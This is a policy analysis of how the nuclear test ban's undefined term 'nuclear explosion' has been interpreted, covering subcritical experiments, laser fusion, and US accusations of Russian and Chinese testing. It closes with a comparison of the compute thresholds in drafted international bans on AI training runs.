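The name of an experiment doesn't settle which side of the line it is on. In 1995, Cochran and Paine defined hydronuclear tests to include both experiments that stayed subcritical and those that became slightly supercritical. Since then, people have mostly used "hydronuclear" for the supercritical ones, which are forbidden, and "subcritical" for the rest.

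### Subcritical experiments

A subcritical experiment also drives plutonium with chemical explosive, but k never reaches 1. The United States has run these experiments since 1997 in a laboratory nearly 1,000 feet under the Nevada desert. *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine, describes how they work. The team seals the device in a steel vessel and places the vessel in the "zero room". As the explosive goes off, an X-ray machine named Cygnus takes pictures through the vessel that show how the plutonium moves, how its density changes and how evenly it implodes. Afterwards the team leaves the vessel at the end of a tunnel and permanently closes the tunnel off.

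The Congressional Research Service counted 28 of these experiments by August 2014, and the 34th took place in May 2024, so the pace fell from more than one a year to about one every 20 months. The pace may pick up again. According to *A critical crew* (Gibson, 2025), Los Alamos planned to begin a new series of five in early 2026, and the last four will use a new machine called ZEUS.

ZEUS is meant to measure how close the plutonium comes to the line. It will send a short burst of neutrons through the device while the explosive is compressing it. The neutrons cause fissions, which cause more fissions, and each gives off gamma rays that a detector can record. Below k = 1 the signal dies away, and k can be calculated from how fast it does. If each generation of fissions takes ten billionths of a second, the signal halves in about 66 billionths of a second when k is 0.9 and about 690 billionths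 when k is 0.99. A growing signal would mean that the experiment had crossed the line.

The same measurement could in principle reassure other governments. Marvin Adams, then a senior NNSA official, told *Arms Control Today* in 2023 that the most reliable way to confirm that no nuclear explosion had occurred was to look for a very rapid drop in neutrons and gamma rays. NNSA had offered that June to let other countries bring radiation detectors to its experiments if those countries allowed the same at theirs. A year later, Kimball wrote, American, Chinese and Russian officials had held no technical talks on the idea.

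Even people who know the subject well blur the line. Gibson's article on the crew describes ZEUS as a way to examine when plutonium "achieves criticality", but a subcritical experiment never reaches criticality. She is more careful in her other article, where she writes that scientists will measure how close the plutonium gets to criticality. Kimball, a prominent defender of the treaty, refers in passing to "very low-yield nuclear test explosions such as these subcritical experiments", though the experiments would violate the treaty if they were nuclear test explosions.

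The confusion had political consequences in late 2025, after President Trump ordered the government to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order could have meant a return to full explosions or more of the tests NNSA was already conducting. Energy Secretary Chris Wright interpreted it as more of the existing tests. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that he said people in Nevada need not worry about seeing a mushroom cloud, and identified the tests he described as subcritical experiments.

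Much less is public about Russia and China. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2016 that Russia had reportedly held subcritical experiments since 1998. Arms Control Wonk's collection *The return of nuclear testing?* includes a 2009 article by the analyst Jeffrey Lewis about subcritical testing at Lop Nur in China. In a 2023 article in the same collection, he calls the activity visible in satellite images of the Russian, Chinese and American test sites worrisome. Such images can show new tunnels and buildings, but a tunnel for a subcritical experiment may look just like one for a hydronuclear experiment.

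### What the United States listed as permitted

The list of permitted activities in the State Department's 1997 analysis of *Article I* goes well beyond reactors, accelerators, computer modelling and subcritical experiments. Many entries involve no nuclear reaction at all, or none that matters:

- designing, producing and remanufacturing nuclear weapons, and changing existing ones

- replacing worn parts
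- flying weapon components on test flights, and testing their mechanical and electrical soundness under various environmental conditions

A second group is laboratory work on weapon materials. Scientists may study the properties of high explosives and fissile material, and they may carry out hydrodynamic experiments, in which explosives drive metal so hard that it flows. Subcritical experiments are hydrodynamic experiments that use fissile material. Scientists may also use pulsed-power machines, which store electrical energy and release it in a very short burst to squeeze or X-ray a sample.

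Other activities on the list release a great deal of nuclear energy. A large power reactor produces about three billion joules of heat a second, equivalent to 0.7 tons of TNT. Over a day, that is about 62 kilotons, roughly four times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. No one thinks of this as an explosion, because the energy is released slowly and k stays at 1.

A reactor's k does not always stay at 1. To raise the power, operators let k rise slightly above 1 for a while, which makes the reactor supercritical. Fewer than one in a hundred fission neutrons emerge late, by seconds or more, and operators keep k so close to 1 that the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons. The power therefore climbs slowly. A burst reactor, which the list also permits, becomes supercritical on the prompt neutrons alone, those that emerge almost immediately, so its power rises sharply in a small fraction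 of a second. Then the fuel heats up and expands, k drops below 1 and the burst ends, leaving the reactor ready for another. Some pulse reactors release more energy in one pulse than four pounds of TNT.

By itself, "no supercritical chain reaction" would forbid machines that the United States has always considered legal. The criterion makes sense only for experiments in which chemical explosive drives fissile material together. The 1997 analysis contains neither this limit nor any criterion, only examples and the assurance that none of them "will constitute a nuclear explosion". A reader has to infer the rule from the word "subcritical" and from later statements such as NNSA's.

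Some entries on the list are also circular. The United States reserved the right to do whatever its stockpile requires, and to experiment with ways of disarming a terrorist's bomb, as long as neither activity involves a nuclear explosion. Whether such an experiment is legal therefore depends on the term the treaty leaves undefined. This is a practical problem. Cochran and Paine warned that a crude bomb might well give several tons of yield if someone tried to disable it by detonating its explosive at one point.

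Chemical explosions need no exemption, whatever their size. Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment*, reported for Reuters that NNSA set one off underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to improve American methods of detecting small nuclear tests. A chemical blast can look like a small nuclear one from a distance, so the treaty provides for voluntary measures to clear up misreadings of monitoring data, as President Clinton explained when he sent it to the U.S. Senate.

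### Laser fusion and the four-pound limit

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is the hardest case for the zero-yield line. It fires 192 laser beams at a target that holds a pellet of deuterium and tritium. Its record shot, on 7 April 2025, produced 8.6 million joules of fusion energy from 2.08 million joules of laser light, according to its operator, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, so the yield was equal to 2.1 kilograms of TNT. The United States considers the experiment legal, although it released about 13 percent more nuclear energy than the four-pound (1.8-kilogram) limit for the hydronuclear tests the country once hoped to keep.

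The April 2025 shot also released its energy faster, since the fusion burn in such a shot lasts well under a billionth of a second. The Department of Energy used to define a "nuclear detonation" as an energy release equivalent to at least four pounds of TNT within about a microsecond. Read literally, that definition covers the April 2025 shot but not the previous record, 5.2 million joules in February 2024.

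The gap will probably widen. In April 2026, NNSA approved a plan to raise the laser's maximum energy to 2.6 million joules (NNSA, 2026). The laboratory expects this to make yields above 30 million joules possible, equivalent to more than seven kilograms of TNT and about four times the old limit. Debris has been damaging the optics (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*), so the laboratory has temporarily lowered the maximum from 2.2 to 1.9 million joules.

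The official reason why this is legal, which the State Department repeated in 1997, is the American argument of 1975 that a suitable vessel can contain the energy. The argument has two weaknesses. It concerned what counts as a *device* under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas the test ban forbids an event, and the United States extended it from one to the other on its own. It would also permit a hydronuclear experiment with a yield of a few pounds of TNT, which a strong enough steel vessel could contain but the zero-yield standard forbids.

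A better reason is that the pellet's fuel limits its yield. The pellet holds less than a milligram, and even a whole milligram of deuterium and tritium would release only about 340 million joules, or the equivalent of 81 kilograms of TNT, if it fused completely. A kilogram of plutonium would release about 19 kilotons if every atom split. A hydronuclear experiment can contain enough fissile material for a very large yield, and the yield stays at a few pounds only because the designers have held the reaction back. They can use the experiment to learn how the reaction begins in a weapon, then let it run in another device. NIF's operators are not holding back a larger reaction. To get a much larger yield, they would need a different pellet and a bigger laser than the current one, which already fills a large building.

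A critic might answer that ignition is also a runaway reaction. Each fusion of deuterium and tritium produces a helium nucleus, which heats the fuel around it, and the hotter fuel fuses faster. This resembles a chain reaction with k above 1, so a rule against self-reinforcing nuclear reactions would cover both. The zero-yield standard covers only the one in which fission neutrons multiply. That choice is convenient for the country with the only facility that has achieved ignition, though the fuel limit provides a rationale that applies to any country.

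An experiment's purpose doesn't decide its legal status either. On 1 October 2025, the laboratory exposed gram-sized samples of weapons-grade plutonium from the cores of an old warhead and a new one to neutrons from a fusion shot, to learn how the plutonium would hold up in a nuclear war. The shot released 3.6 million joules, equivalent to 0.9 kilograms of TNT. The experiment was legal because a few grams of plutonium cannot sustain a chain reaction under those conditions, even though the shot released nuclear energy rapidly and the work served a weapons programme.

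The table lists some of these cases in order of the nuclear energy they release. The first two are the hypothetical experiments with k values of 0.99 and 1.01.

| Event | Nuclear energy released | Equivalent in TNT | Zero-yield standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive-driven experiment, k = 0.99 | 20 joules | 0.005 grams | allows it |
| Explosive-driven experiment, k = 1.01 | 55 joules | 0.013 grams | forbids it |
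| Plutonium exposure at NIF, October 2025 | 3.6 million joules | 0.9 kilograms | allows it |
| Hydronuclear test at the four-pound limit | 7.6 million joules | 1.8 kilograms | forbids it |
| Record shot at NIF, April 2025 | 8.6 million joules | 2.1 kilograms | allows it |
| Large power reactor, one second | 3 billion joules | 0.7 tons | allows it |

The last column switches back and forth as the energy rises because the line depends on the kind of process, not the amount of energy. No yield limit could reproduce that line. A limit below 2.1 kilograms would have banned the record laser shot, and any limit above that would have allowed hydronuclear tests with yields of four pounds.

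## Do the nuclear powers share one meaning, and has anyone broken it?

The United States maintains that the other four recognised nuclear powers also understand the treaty to ban any test that produces a supercritical chain reaction. It accuses two of them, Russia and China, of conducting such tests. The accusation depends on the claim that they share this understanding, because if Russia never accepted it, Russia could carry out a test that released nuclear energy equivalent to a few grams of TNT and deny in good faith that this was a nuclear explosion.

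### An understanding without a text

In October 1999, as the Senate prepared to vote on the treaty, the Clinton administration issued a fact sheet answering opponents' arguments, which it called "fictions." One of these, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), was that neither Russia nor China had agreed to the American view of what the treaty bans. The administration replied that the negotiators had reached "a shared understanding," after detailed technical discussions with both countries, that the treaty banned all nuclear explosions, including hydronuclear tests, but allowed subcritical experiments.

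The opponents still had a point, because the five powers had held their discussions in private and the administration could offer senators only the negotiating record and its own account of it. A signed statement from Moscow and Beijing would have been stronger evidence. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed (Péczeli and Goodwin 2020, *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate*). It is hard to tell how many senators voted against it because of the missing definition. Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that the debate centred on whether the laboratories could maintain the warheads without tests and on the unfinished monitoring network.

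The Obama administration tried again. In September 2011 an under secretary of state said the administration had begun to engage the U.S. Senate on ratification, and six days later the State Department released two more fact sheets. In one, the department asserted that the CTBT is a zero-yield treaty. In the other, it gathered past statements by officials of all five powers as evidence.

Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, objected in The Daily Signal that the department was passing off an assertion as a fact. He argued that remarks by officials of five governments do not amount to an agreement among them. He cited a 2009 report by a commission on nuclear strategy that Congress had appointed. The commission's members disagreed about ratifying the treaty, but all wanted the five powers to agree first on a "clear and precise definition of banned and permitted test activity".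 Some believed that countries with a looser reading might conduct tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

Spring was right that there was no such agreement, but the worry about hundreds of tons is less convincing. Russia had accepted a ban without thresholds in 1996, and in 2017 its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, wrote with the head of the CTBTO that Article I bans nuclear explosions "whatever the yield". A government that says this could still believe that a chain reaction worth a gram of TNT is too small to be an explosion, but it could hardly believe that of 300 tons. Governments can therefore disagree in good faith only over a narrow range, from k = 1 to a yield of perhaps a few kilograms, where the chemical explosive still releases most of the energy.

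Within that narrow range, the evidence of agreement is weaker than it looks. Kimball claims that the major negotiating parties share the American reading, but his source is a fact sheet from the State Department itself. Lynn Rusten, a former arms-control official at the White House and the State Department, seems less sure. In Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing*, she recommends that American, Russian and Chinese experts start discussing "how each country understands its moratorium commitment".

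### How treaty law handles an undefined word

Treaties often leave words undefined. Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contain rules for interpreting treaties. The United States and France are not parties to the convention, but governments generally accept both articles as customary law.

An interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of the word, in its context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. An explosion is ordinarily a sudden, violent release of energy, and by that definition a hydronuclear experiment is mainly a chemical explosion. The context supports a broader ban, since Article I prohibits "any" nuclear explosion and the preamble refers to constraining the improvement of nuclear weapons. But the treaty's purpose doesn't put the limit at k = 1 either. Subcritical experiments also help weapons designers, so a reader who relied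 on the preamble alone might conclude that those are banned too.

The interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements and practice, so far as these show a common interpretation. In September 2016 the five powers jointly declared that a nuclear test explosion would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty". The Security Council recognised their statement in a resolution that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). The statement was a real commitment, but it left "nuclear explosion" undefined. The moratoria are also evidence, at least about explosions big enough for other countries to notice. They reveal little about how Russia or China would classify a one-gram test, because a state that had carried one out would have kept quiet. Strictly speaking, the treaty also has no parties yet whose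 practice could count, because it isn't in force.

If the meaning remains ambiguous, the interpreter may turn to the negotiating record, which is the strongest part of the American case. By 1996 everyone in Geneva knew that a ban without thresholds was meant to stop hydronuclear tests, because some of the five nuclear powers had spent so long trying to keep them legal. An Arms Control Association guide to the treaty bases the zero-yield reading on this record and on Clinton's proposal of August 1995. The private technical discussions are weaker evidence, because only five of the more than 180 governments that have signed the treaty took part.

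So an unwritten understanding carries some weight, and the critics go too far if they conclude otherwise. A fair-minded judge would probably find that the treaty bans hydronuclear tests, but the question is not before a judge. States can take a dispute over the treaty's meaning to the International Court of Justice only if both sides consent, and even that provision does not apply until the treaty enters into force.

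Until then, signatories have only the duty in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that has signed but not ratified can end this duty by making clear that it doesn't intend to join. In October 2025 the United States told a United Nations committee that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification, which is not quite a statement that it doesn't intend to join. An accuser would also have to show that a one-gram test defeats the purpose of the whole treaty, which is harder than showing that it breaks Article I.

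### Russia, 2019

On 29 May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said in a speech at the Hudson Institute that Russia was "probably" not observing its testing moratorium in a way consistent with the zero-yield standard. The suspected tests were hydronuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. When a reporter asked whether Russia was conducting them, Ashley said only that the Russians "have the capability to do it the way they are set up".

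Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, called the accusation "a crude provocation" and pointed out that the United States had not ratified the treaty. Ashley had given no date, yield or measurement, so neither the CTBTO nor NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors seismic signals for nuclear tests, had an event to look up. They might have found nothing even with a date, because only the chemical explosion would register from a distance.

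According to Kimball, the State Department's annual compliance reports added nothing to the charge after 2021. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, revived it in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament, annexed to his *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He said the government had previously assessed that Russia was "conducting supercritical nuclear weapons tests". This is more definite than Ashley's wording, but he offered no new evidence.

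DiNanno accused Russia of breaking its moratorium, not the treaty. That makes the question of meaning harder, because a moratorium is a promise a government makes alone, in its own words. Lavrov reportedly gave a flat denial. He didn't defend small tests as lawful, as he might have if Russia read the ban more loosely. But a government with something to hide would also prefer a denial to discussing its underground work, so his answer doesn't settle how Russia understands its promise.

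### China, 22 June 2020

American suspicions of China also became public in August 2019, when the State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before. That phrase could cover lawful subcritical experiments, and the department did not conclude that China had violated the treaty (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

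DiNanno went much further in his February 2026 speech. He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He alleged that the Chinese military had used "decoupling", which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

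Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, presented some evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 about 720 kilometres away, which he placed at China's Lop Nur test site. Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion". He said the data fitted neither a mining blast nor an earthquake.

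The CTBTO's position, or at least its emphasis, shifted. On the day of President Trump's testing order, Executive Secretary Robert Floyd (2025) said in a statement that the monitoring network "can and will detect" any nuclear test explosion anywhere. In a statement after DiNanno's speech, Floyd (2026) said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and that it had detected nothing matching a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. On 17 February, Floyd (2026) reported that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, on the morning of 22 June 2020, and that its data alone could not establish their cause.

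The February statements are compatible because a network can record a tremor without being able to identify it as a test. The October 2025 promise was too strong. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the two events only in his second February statement.

NORSAR independently detected a small signal from the Lop Nur region but could not determine exactly where it originated. NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" and could neither confirm nor deny a test.

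Philipp Rombach makes a much firmer case against China in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP. He argues that the first signal was a nuclear explosion in a cavity and the second was the cavity collapsing.

| Reading | What happened | Yield | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department | one explosion at Lop Nur | about 10 tons before any allowance for muffling, according to SWP | a muffled nuclear test |
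| CTBTO | two events, 12 seconds apart | far below 500 tons | cannot be established from its data alone |
| NORSAR | a small signal from the Lop Nur region | 3–15 tons, according to Osugi | an explosion or a small earthquake |
| Rombach | an explosion, then a collapsing cavity | 200–400 tons, if muffled | probably a nuclear test |

### Why a small test is hard to recognise

For an explosion packed tightly into hard rock in a geologically stable region, seismologists often use the formula

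magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons).

At 500 tons it gives a magnitude of 4.2. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons, which is within NORSAR's range. Earthquakes of at least that size occur hundreds of times a day worldwide, so the difficulty is telling whether a detected event was an explosion or an earthquake.

Seismologists then compare two kinds of wave. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction and mostly produces compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. The 2020 signal had strong compressional waves, as an explosion should. But an earthquake sends out its waves unevenly, so a station in the right direction may receive strong compressional waves and weak shear waves from one. NORSAR could have checked for this with recordings from several sides, but it had only one good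 station.

A single station also gives a poor location. If its estimate of the signal's direction is off by 5 degrees, the error at 720 kilometres is about 63 kilometres. Floyd's published coordinates put the two events nearly 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi places both well over 100 kilometres from the test site. An explosion and the collapse of its cavity would have to happen in the same place. For Rombach's account to be right, the error must therefore be large enough to bring the two events together, and larger still to move them to Lop Nur. The United States may have better data from its own stations, but it has not published enough for outsiders to check.

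Muffling also makes the yield uncertain. A charge in tightly packed rock crushes its surroundings and sends out a strong wave. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands first and presses on the walls more gently, so less of its energy goes into seismic waves. The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was by a factor of 70, in a salt dome. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report that puts the factor at 20 to 40 for rock other than salt, and China tested in granite and other kinds of rock at Lop Nur. If NORSAR's 3 to 15 tons came from a muffled explosion, its real yield could have been from 60 to 600 tons.

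Rombach multiplies the American estimate of 10 tons by the same factors to get 200 to 400 tons. He argues that a yield so large "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion, because lawful experiments release much less. This argument is circular, because the yield is that large only if someone muffled the explosion, and the main reason to suppose so is the suspicion of a secret nuclear test. Without the multiplication, the yield is 10 tons, which is unremarkable for a chemical explosion. The CTBT provides for voluntary notice of chemical blasts only from 300 tons.

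His other argument deserves more weight. He points out that China has rejected the accusation without offering a convincing alternative explanation, and has declined an invitation to visit the American test site. China can't easily prove that nothing happened six years ago, but it could release its own seismic records or let foreign scientists visit its test site. Its refusal is a reason for suspicion, though other secretive military programmes would behave the same way.

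Radioactive particles or gases could have settled the matter, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any. This doesn't clear China, since a small, well-contained explosion may leak very little.

The treaty allows inspectors to search for remaining traces only once it is in force. Its protocol limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. The CTBTO's two locations would not fit into one such area, so the accuser would first need to narrow down where to look. The treaty also leaves states to make the final judgement about what happened. As Osugi points out, it contains no procedure for calculating a yield. That is at least consistent with a ban that has no yield limit.

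Monitors can sometimes detect explosions much smaller than 500 tons. Péczeli and Goodwin, as quoted by Liang, reported that recordings of past explosions at a known test site can serve as templates. By matching new signals against them, the network may detect explosions there down to a few tons or less. If a state used a new site or muffled the explosion, the signals would match the templates less closely. But the National Academies thought that testers could not be sure in advance how much muffling they would get.

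The Clinton administration had expected some tests to escape notice. When it called the treaty effectively verifiable in 1999, it meant that a test too small for the United States to detect would also be too small to undermine the American deterrent. The 2012 National Academies report largely supports this for major new weapons, which would need several tests of many kilotons. But it also found that tests of 100 tons to one kiloton could help a country improve its warhead designs. China, with only 45 past tests, might gain more from them than the United States.

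NNSA set off a chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026 as an experiment in detecting muffled nuclear tests like those it accuses China of conducting (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability*, 2026). It used radioactive tracers as well as explosives, and will use the results to check its models and refine its detection algorithms. Better algorithms may also help analysts reexamine the 2020 recordings, although those come from only one station.

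### Testing "on an equal basis"

President Trump had announced his order to test in a social media post on 30 October 2025, a few hours before he met the Chinese president. He wrote that he had given the order to the "Department of War" because of other countries' testing programmes.

The instruction puzzled specialists, partly because it went to the Pentagon, which tests missiles, while the Department of Energy tests warheads. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast recorded within days, Lewis and Stein (2025) first took the president to mean missiles. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. But the United States already tests its missiles regularly, so an order to start would have been pointless.

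Vice President Vance said that "sometimes you've got to test" the arsenal to make sure it works, which could describe any of these activities. Defense Secretary Hegseth spoke of "resuming testing" and said his department would work with the Department of Energy. Stein guessed from the future tense that nobody had briefed Hegseth. Trump then said on television that Russia and China were testing in secret and that "we're going to test nuclear weapons like other countries do". Energy Secretary Wright gave the mildest interpretation, that the order meant more of the existing subcritical experiments.

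In February 2026 DiNanno gave a more alarming explanation, saying that by "an equal basis" the president meant Russian and Chinese tests that violated their moratoria. The United States describes the Russian tests as supercritical, so an American programme on an equal basis with them would cross the line that the United States itself draws, unlike the subcritical experiments Wright had described. DiNanno announced no such programme, and neither explanation has been withdrawn.

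By October 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive testing, and members of both houses of Congress had introduced bills to prevent it. Kimball estimates that the country would need at least 18 months to prepare a simple demonstration explosion and up to 36 or more for a fully instrumented one. Rombach cites a Clinton-era directive that gives six to ten months for a basic test. Kimball says even hydronuclear tests would require expensive changes to the underground laboratory in Nevada.

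Other countries reacted to the order as if it might mean explosions. Russia's defence minister proposed preparing for tests and said the Novaya Zemlya site could be ready at short notice. At the United Nations on 31 October, 174 states voted for an annual resolution supporting the treaty, and only the United States voted against it.

The accusation against China also matters in American law. Rombach writes that the testing moratorium Congress passed in 1992 has a clause, still in force, that would let the United States resume testing if another state tests. If the government formally relied on the events of June 2020, a signal that NORSAR cannot identify could become the legal basis for an American nuclear explosion. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report in September that American officials had been quietly discussing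 China's arsenal with Beijing, amid doubts about China's compliance with the ban.

### Visits and measurements at the test sites

Since inspections under the treaty must wait, several people have proposed that the nuclear powers open their test sites voluntarily. In 2005 the Arms Control Association and other groups suggested confidence-building measures at the sites, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature. Besides NNSA's offer to admit foreign radiation detectors, the Biden administration invited observers from the other four powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

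Kimball's proposal is the most specific. The nuclear powers would agree on standard equipment to measure neutrons close to an experiment and indicate whether a self-sustaining chain reaction took place. Independent scientists or CTBTO staff could help operate it. The arrangement would mainly concern the United States, Russia and China, since France has closed its test site and Britain has none of its own.

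Such equipment would work where distant seismometers cannot, because the neutron signal fades when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. To agree on the equipment, the three governments would also have to agree on which signal counts as a violation. They could do this in a technical document without reopening the treaty, and their agreement would come close to the precise definition that the 2009 commission wanted.

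But detectors monitor only the experiments where the host allows them. A government could show its visitors a subcritical experiment in one tunnel and carry out a supercritical one in another. Regular access to the whole site would make this harder, but it would also expose more secrets, and neither Russia nor China has accepted even the monitoring of selected experiments. Advance notice of large chemical explosions would be easier to accept. Osugi thinks it might prevent some suspicions of this kind, though a requirement to announce explosions of 300 tons or more would not have covered a 10-ton blast.

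### Definition or detection?

Adopting Cochran and Paine's written definition in 1996 would not have changed the dispute over Lop Nur, because nobody argues that the treaty permits a muffled nuclear explosion of 200 tons. DiNanno alleged that the Chinese military hid its tests "because it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". If he is right, China understood that the ban covered its tests, and if he is wrong, there may have been no test to classify.

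A definition would have made more difference to the Russian case. Russia could not have denied the charge on the unstated ground that a very small chain reaction is not an explosion, and the accusation would have rested on words Russia had signed instead of a standard that American officials describe as shared. But Ashley still could not have pointed to a specific event, and Lavrov could have given the same answer.

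Even with Article I unchanged, foreign scientists with neutron detectors beside every experiment at the three active sites could have checked the accusation against Russia within a day of any test. If they had found k slightly above 1, Russia might have argued that so small a reaction was not an explosion, and the missing definition would have mattered a great deal. That dispute has not arisen so far because detection is poor.

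Most of the trouble up to 2026 therefore comes from weak detection, and politics causes much of that weakness. Inspectors can't go to Lop Nur because nine states, including the United States and China, have not ratified the treaty. The monitoring network also depends on governments for funding, and according to Rombach, the United States had not yet paid its 2026 contribution as of August.

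## What do the drafted bans on training runs prohibit?

No ban on training runs is in force, and governments are still discussing whether to have one. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree to keep humans in control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In September, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of Parliament had asked Burnham to back a ban, and that the government thought it the wrong approach. The same month, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

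The existing texts are proposals, but some are detailed enough to show where disputes would start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that four specify an amount of computing. One is the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Scher and colleagues published in 2025. The others are *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025).

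Two other texts start from a model's capabilities. In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress.

| Text | What it bans | Limit | Post-training | What needs approval |
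|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | training more powerful systems than GPT-4, for at least six months | none | no mention | nothing |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | training runs above the limit | 10^24 FLOP | separate limit of 10^23 FLOP | runs above 10^22 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path*, per Koopmanschap and Barten | training above the limit, and faster computing clusters | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP a second | licence for changes that increase capability, whatever their size | training above 10^25 FLOP |
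| Aguirre, per Koopmanschap and Barten | the same two things | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP a second | no separate limit | training above 10^25 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | training above a limit that officials revise | 10^25 FLOP, per Koopmanschap and Barten | no separate limit | no separate tier |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, permanent ban | building or deploying superintelligence | none | no separate rule | nothing, since the ban is total |
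| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, temporary pause | work on advanced AI | systems trained on 10^25 operations or more | no separate limit | advanced AI, once the pause ends |

### What the MIRI draft counts as a training run

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. They list pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. They also include large searches for the best training settings, if those searches update parameters. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by calling its work a product update. An hour of fine-tuning on a single chip also counts as a training run, though it is far too small to reach any of the limits.

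The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and get approval for them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

The limit is lower for post-training because of existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using these models, but they could stop large modifications. The draft therefore treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. If a company continued pretraining such a model for another 5 × 10^23 FLOP, it would use five times the limit, even though training a new model with that much compute would be legal with approval.

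Because this limit is a fixed number of operations, it restricts big models more than small ones. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, 10^23 FLOP allows about 830 billion tokens of further training for a model with 20 billion parameters, but about 42 billion tokens for one with 400 billion parameters. The drafters presumably accept this because they worry more about the larger old models.

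The draft also keeps developers from lowering their operation count by changing the precision of the numbers they use. An H100 chip performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so if the agreement counted only 16-bit equivalents, a developer might claim that 10^24 8-bit operations amounted to 5 × 10^23. The draft counts the 16-bit equivalents or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher, so this developer's count is 10^24. Using numbers more precise than 16-bit doesn't lower the count either, although the definition gives no conversion rate for them.

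The developer's intent hardly matters under the draft, which defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If a training run exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that its aim is superintelligence, and inspectors would not have to prove it. A government accused over a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP could not defend itself by showing that the model was meant to translate legal contracts.

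### Words the MIRI draft leaves open

These definitions are much more careful than anything in the test ban treaty about explosions, but they still leave room for disputes, most obviously over the word "run". Article IV prohibits "any training run" above the limit. In the commentary on the definitions, Scher and colleagues write that Article IV sets its thresholds by "the total operations used to train an AI", which is a different rule. Suppose a developer pretrains a new model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then carries out two rounds of fine-tuning with 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every run is under its limit, but the total is 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP. An accuser would cite the commentary to call this a violation, and the developer would reply that the article limits only individual runs.

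The protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty adds up the yields of explosions that are close together, but the MIRI draft has no similar rule for training runs in its definitions or in Article IV.

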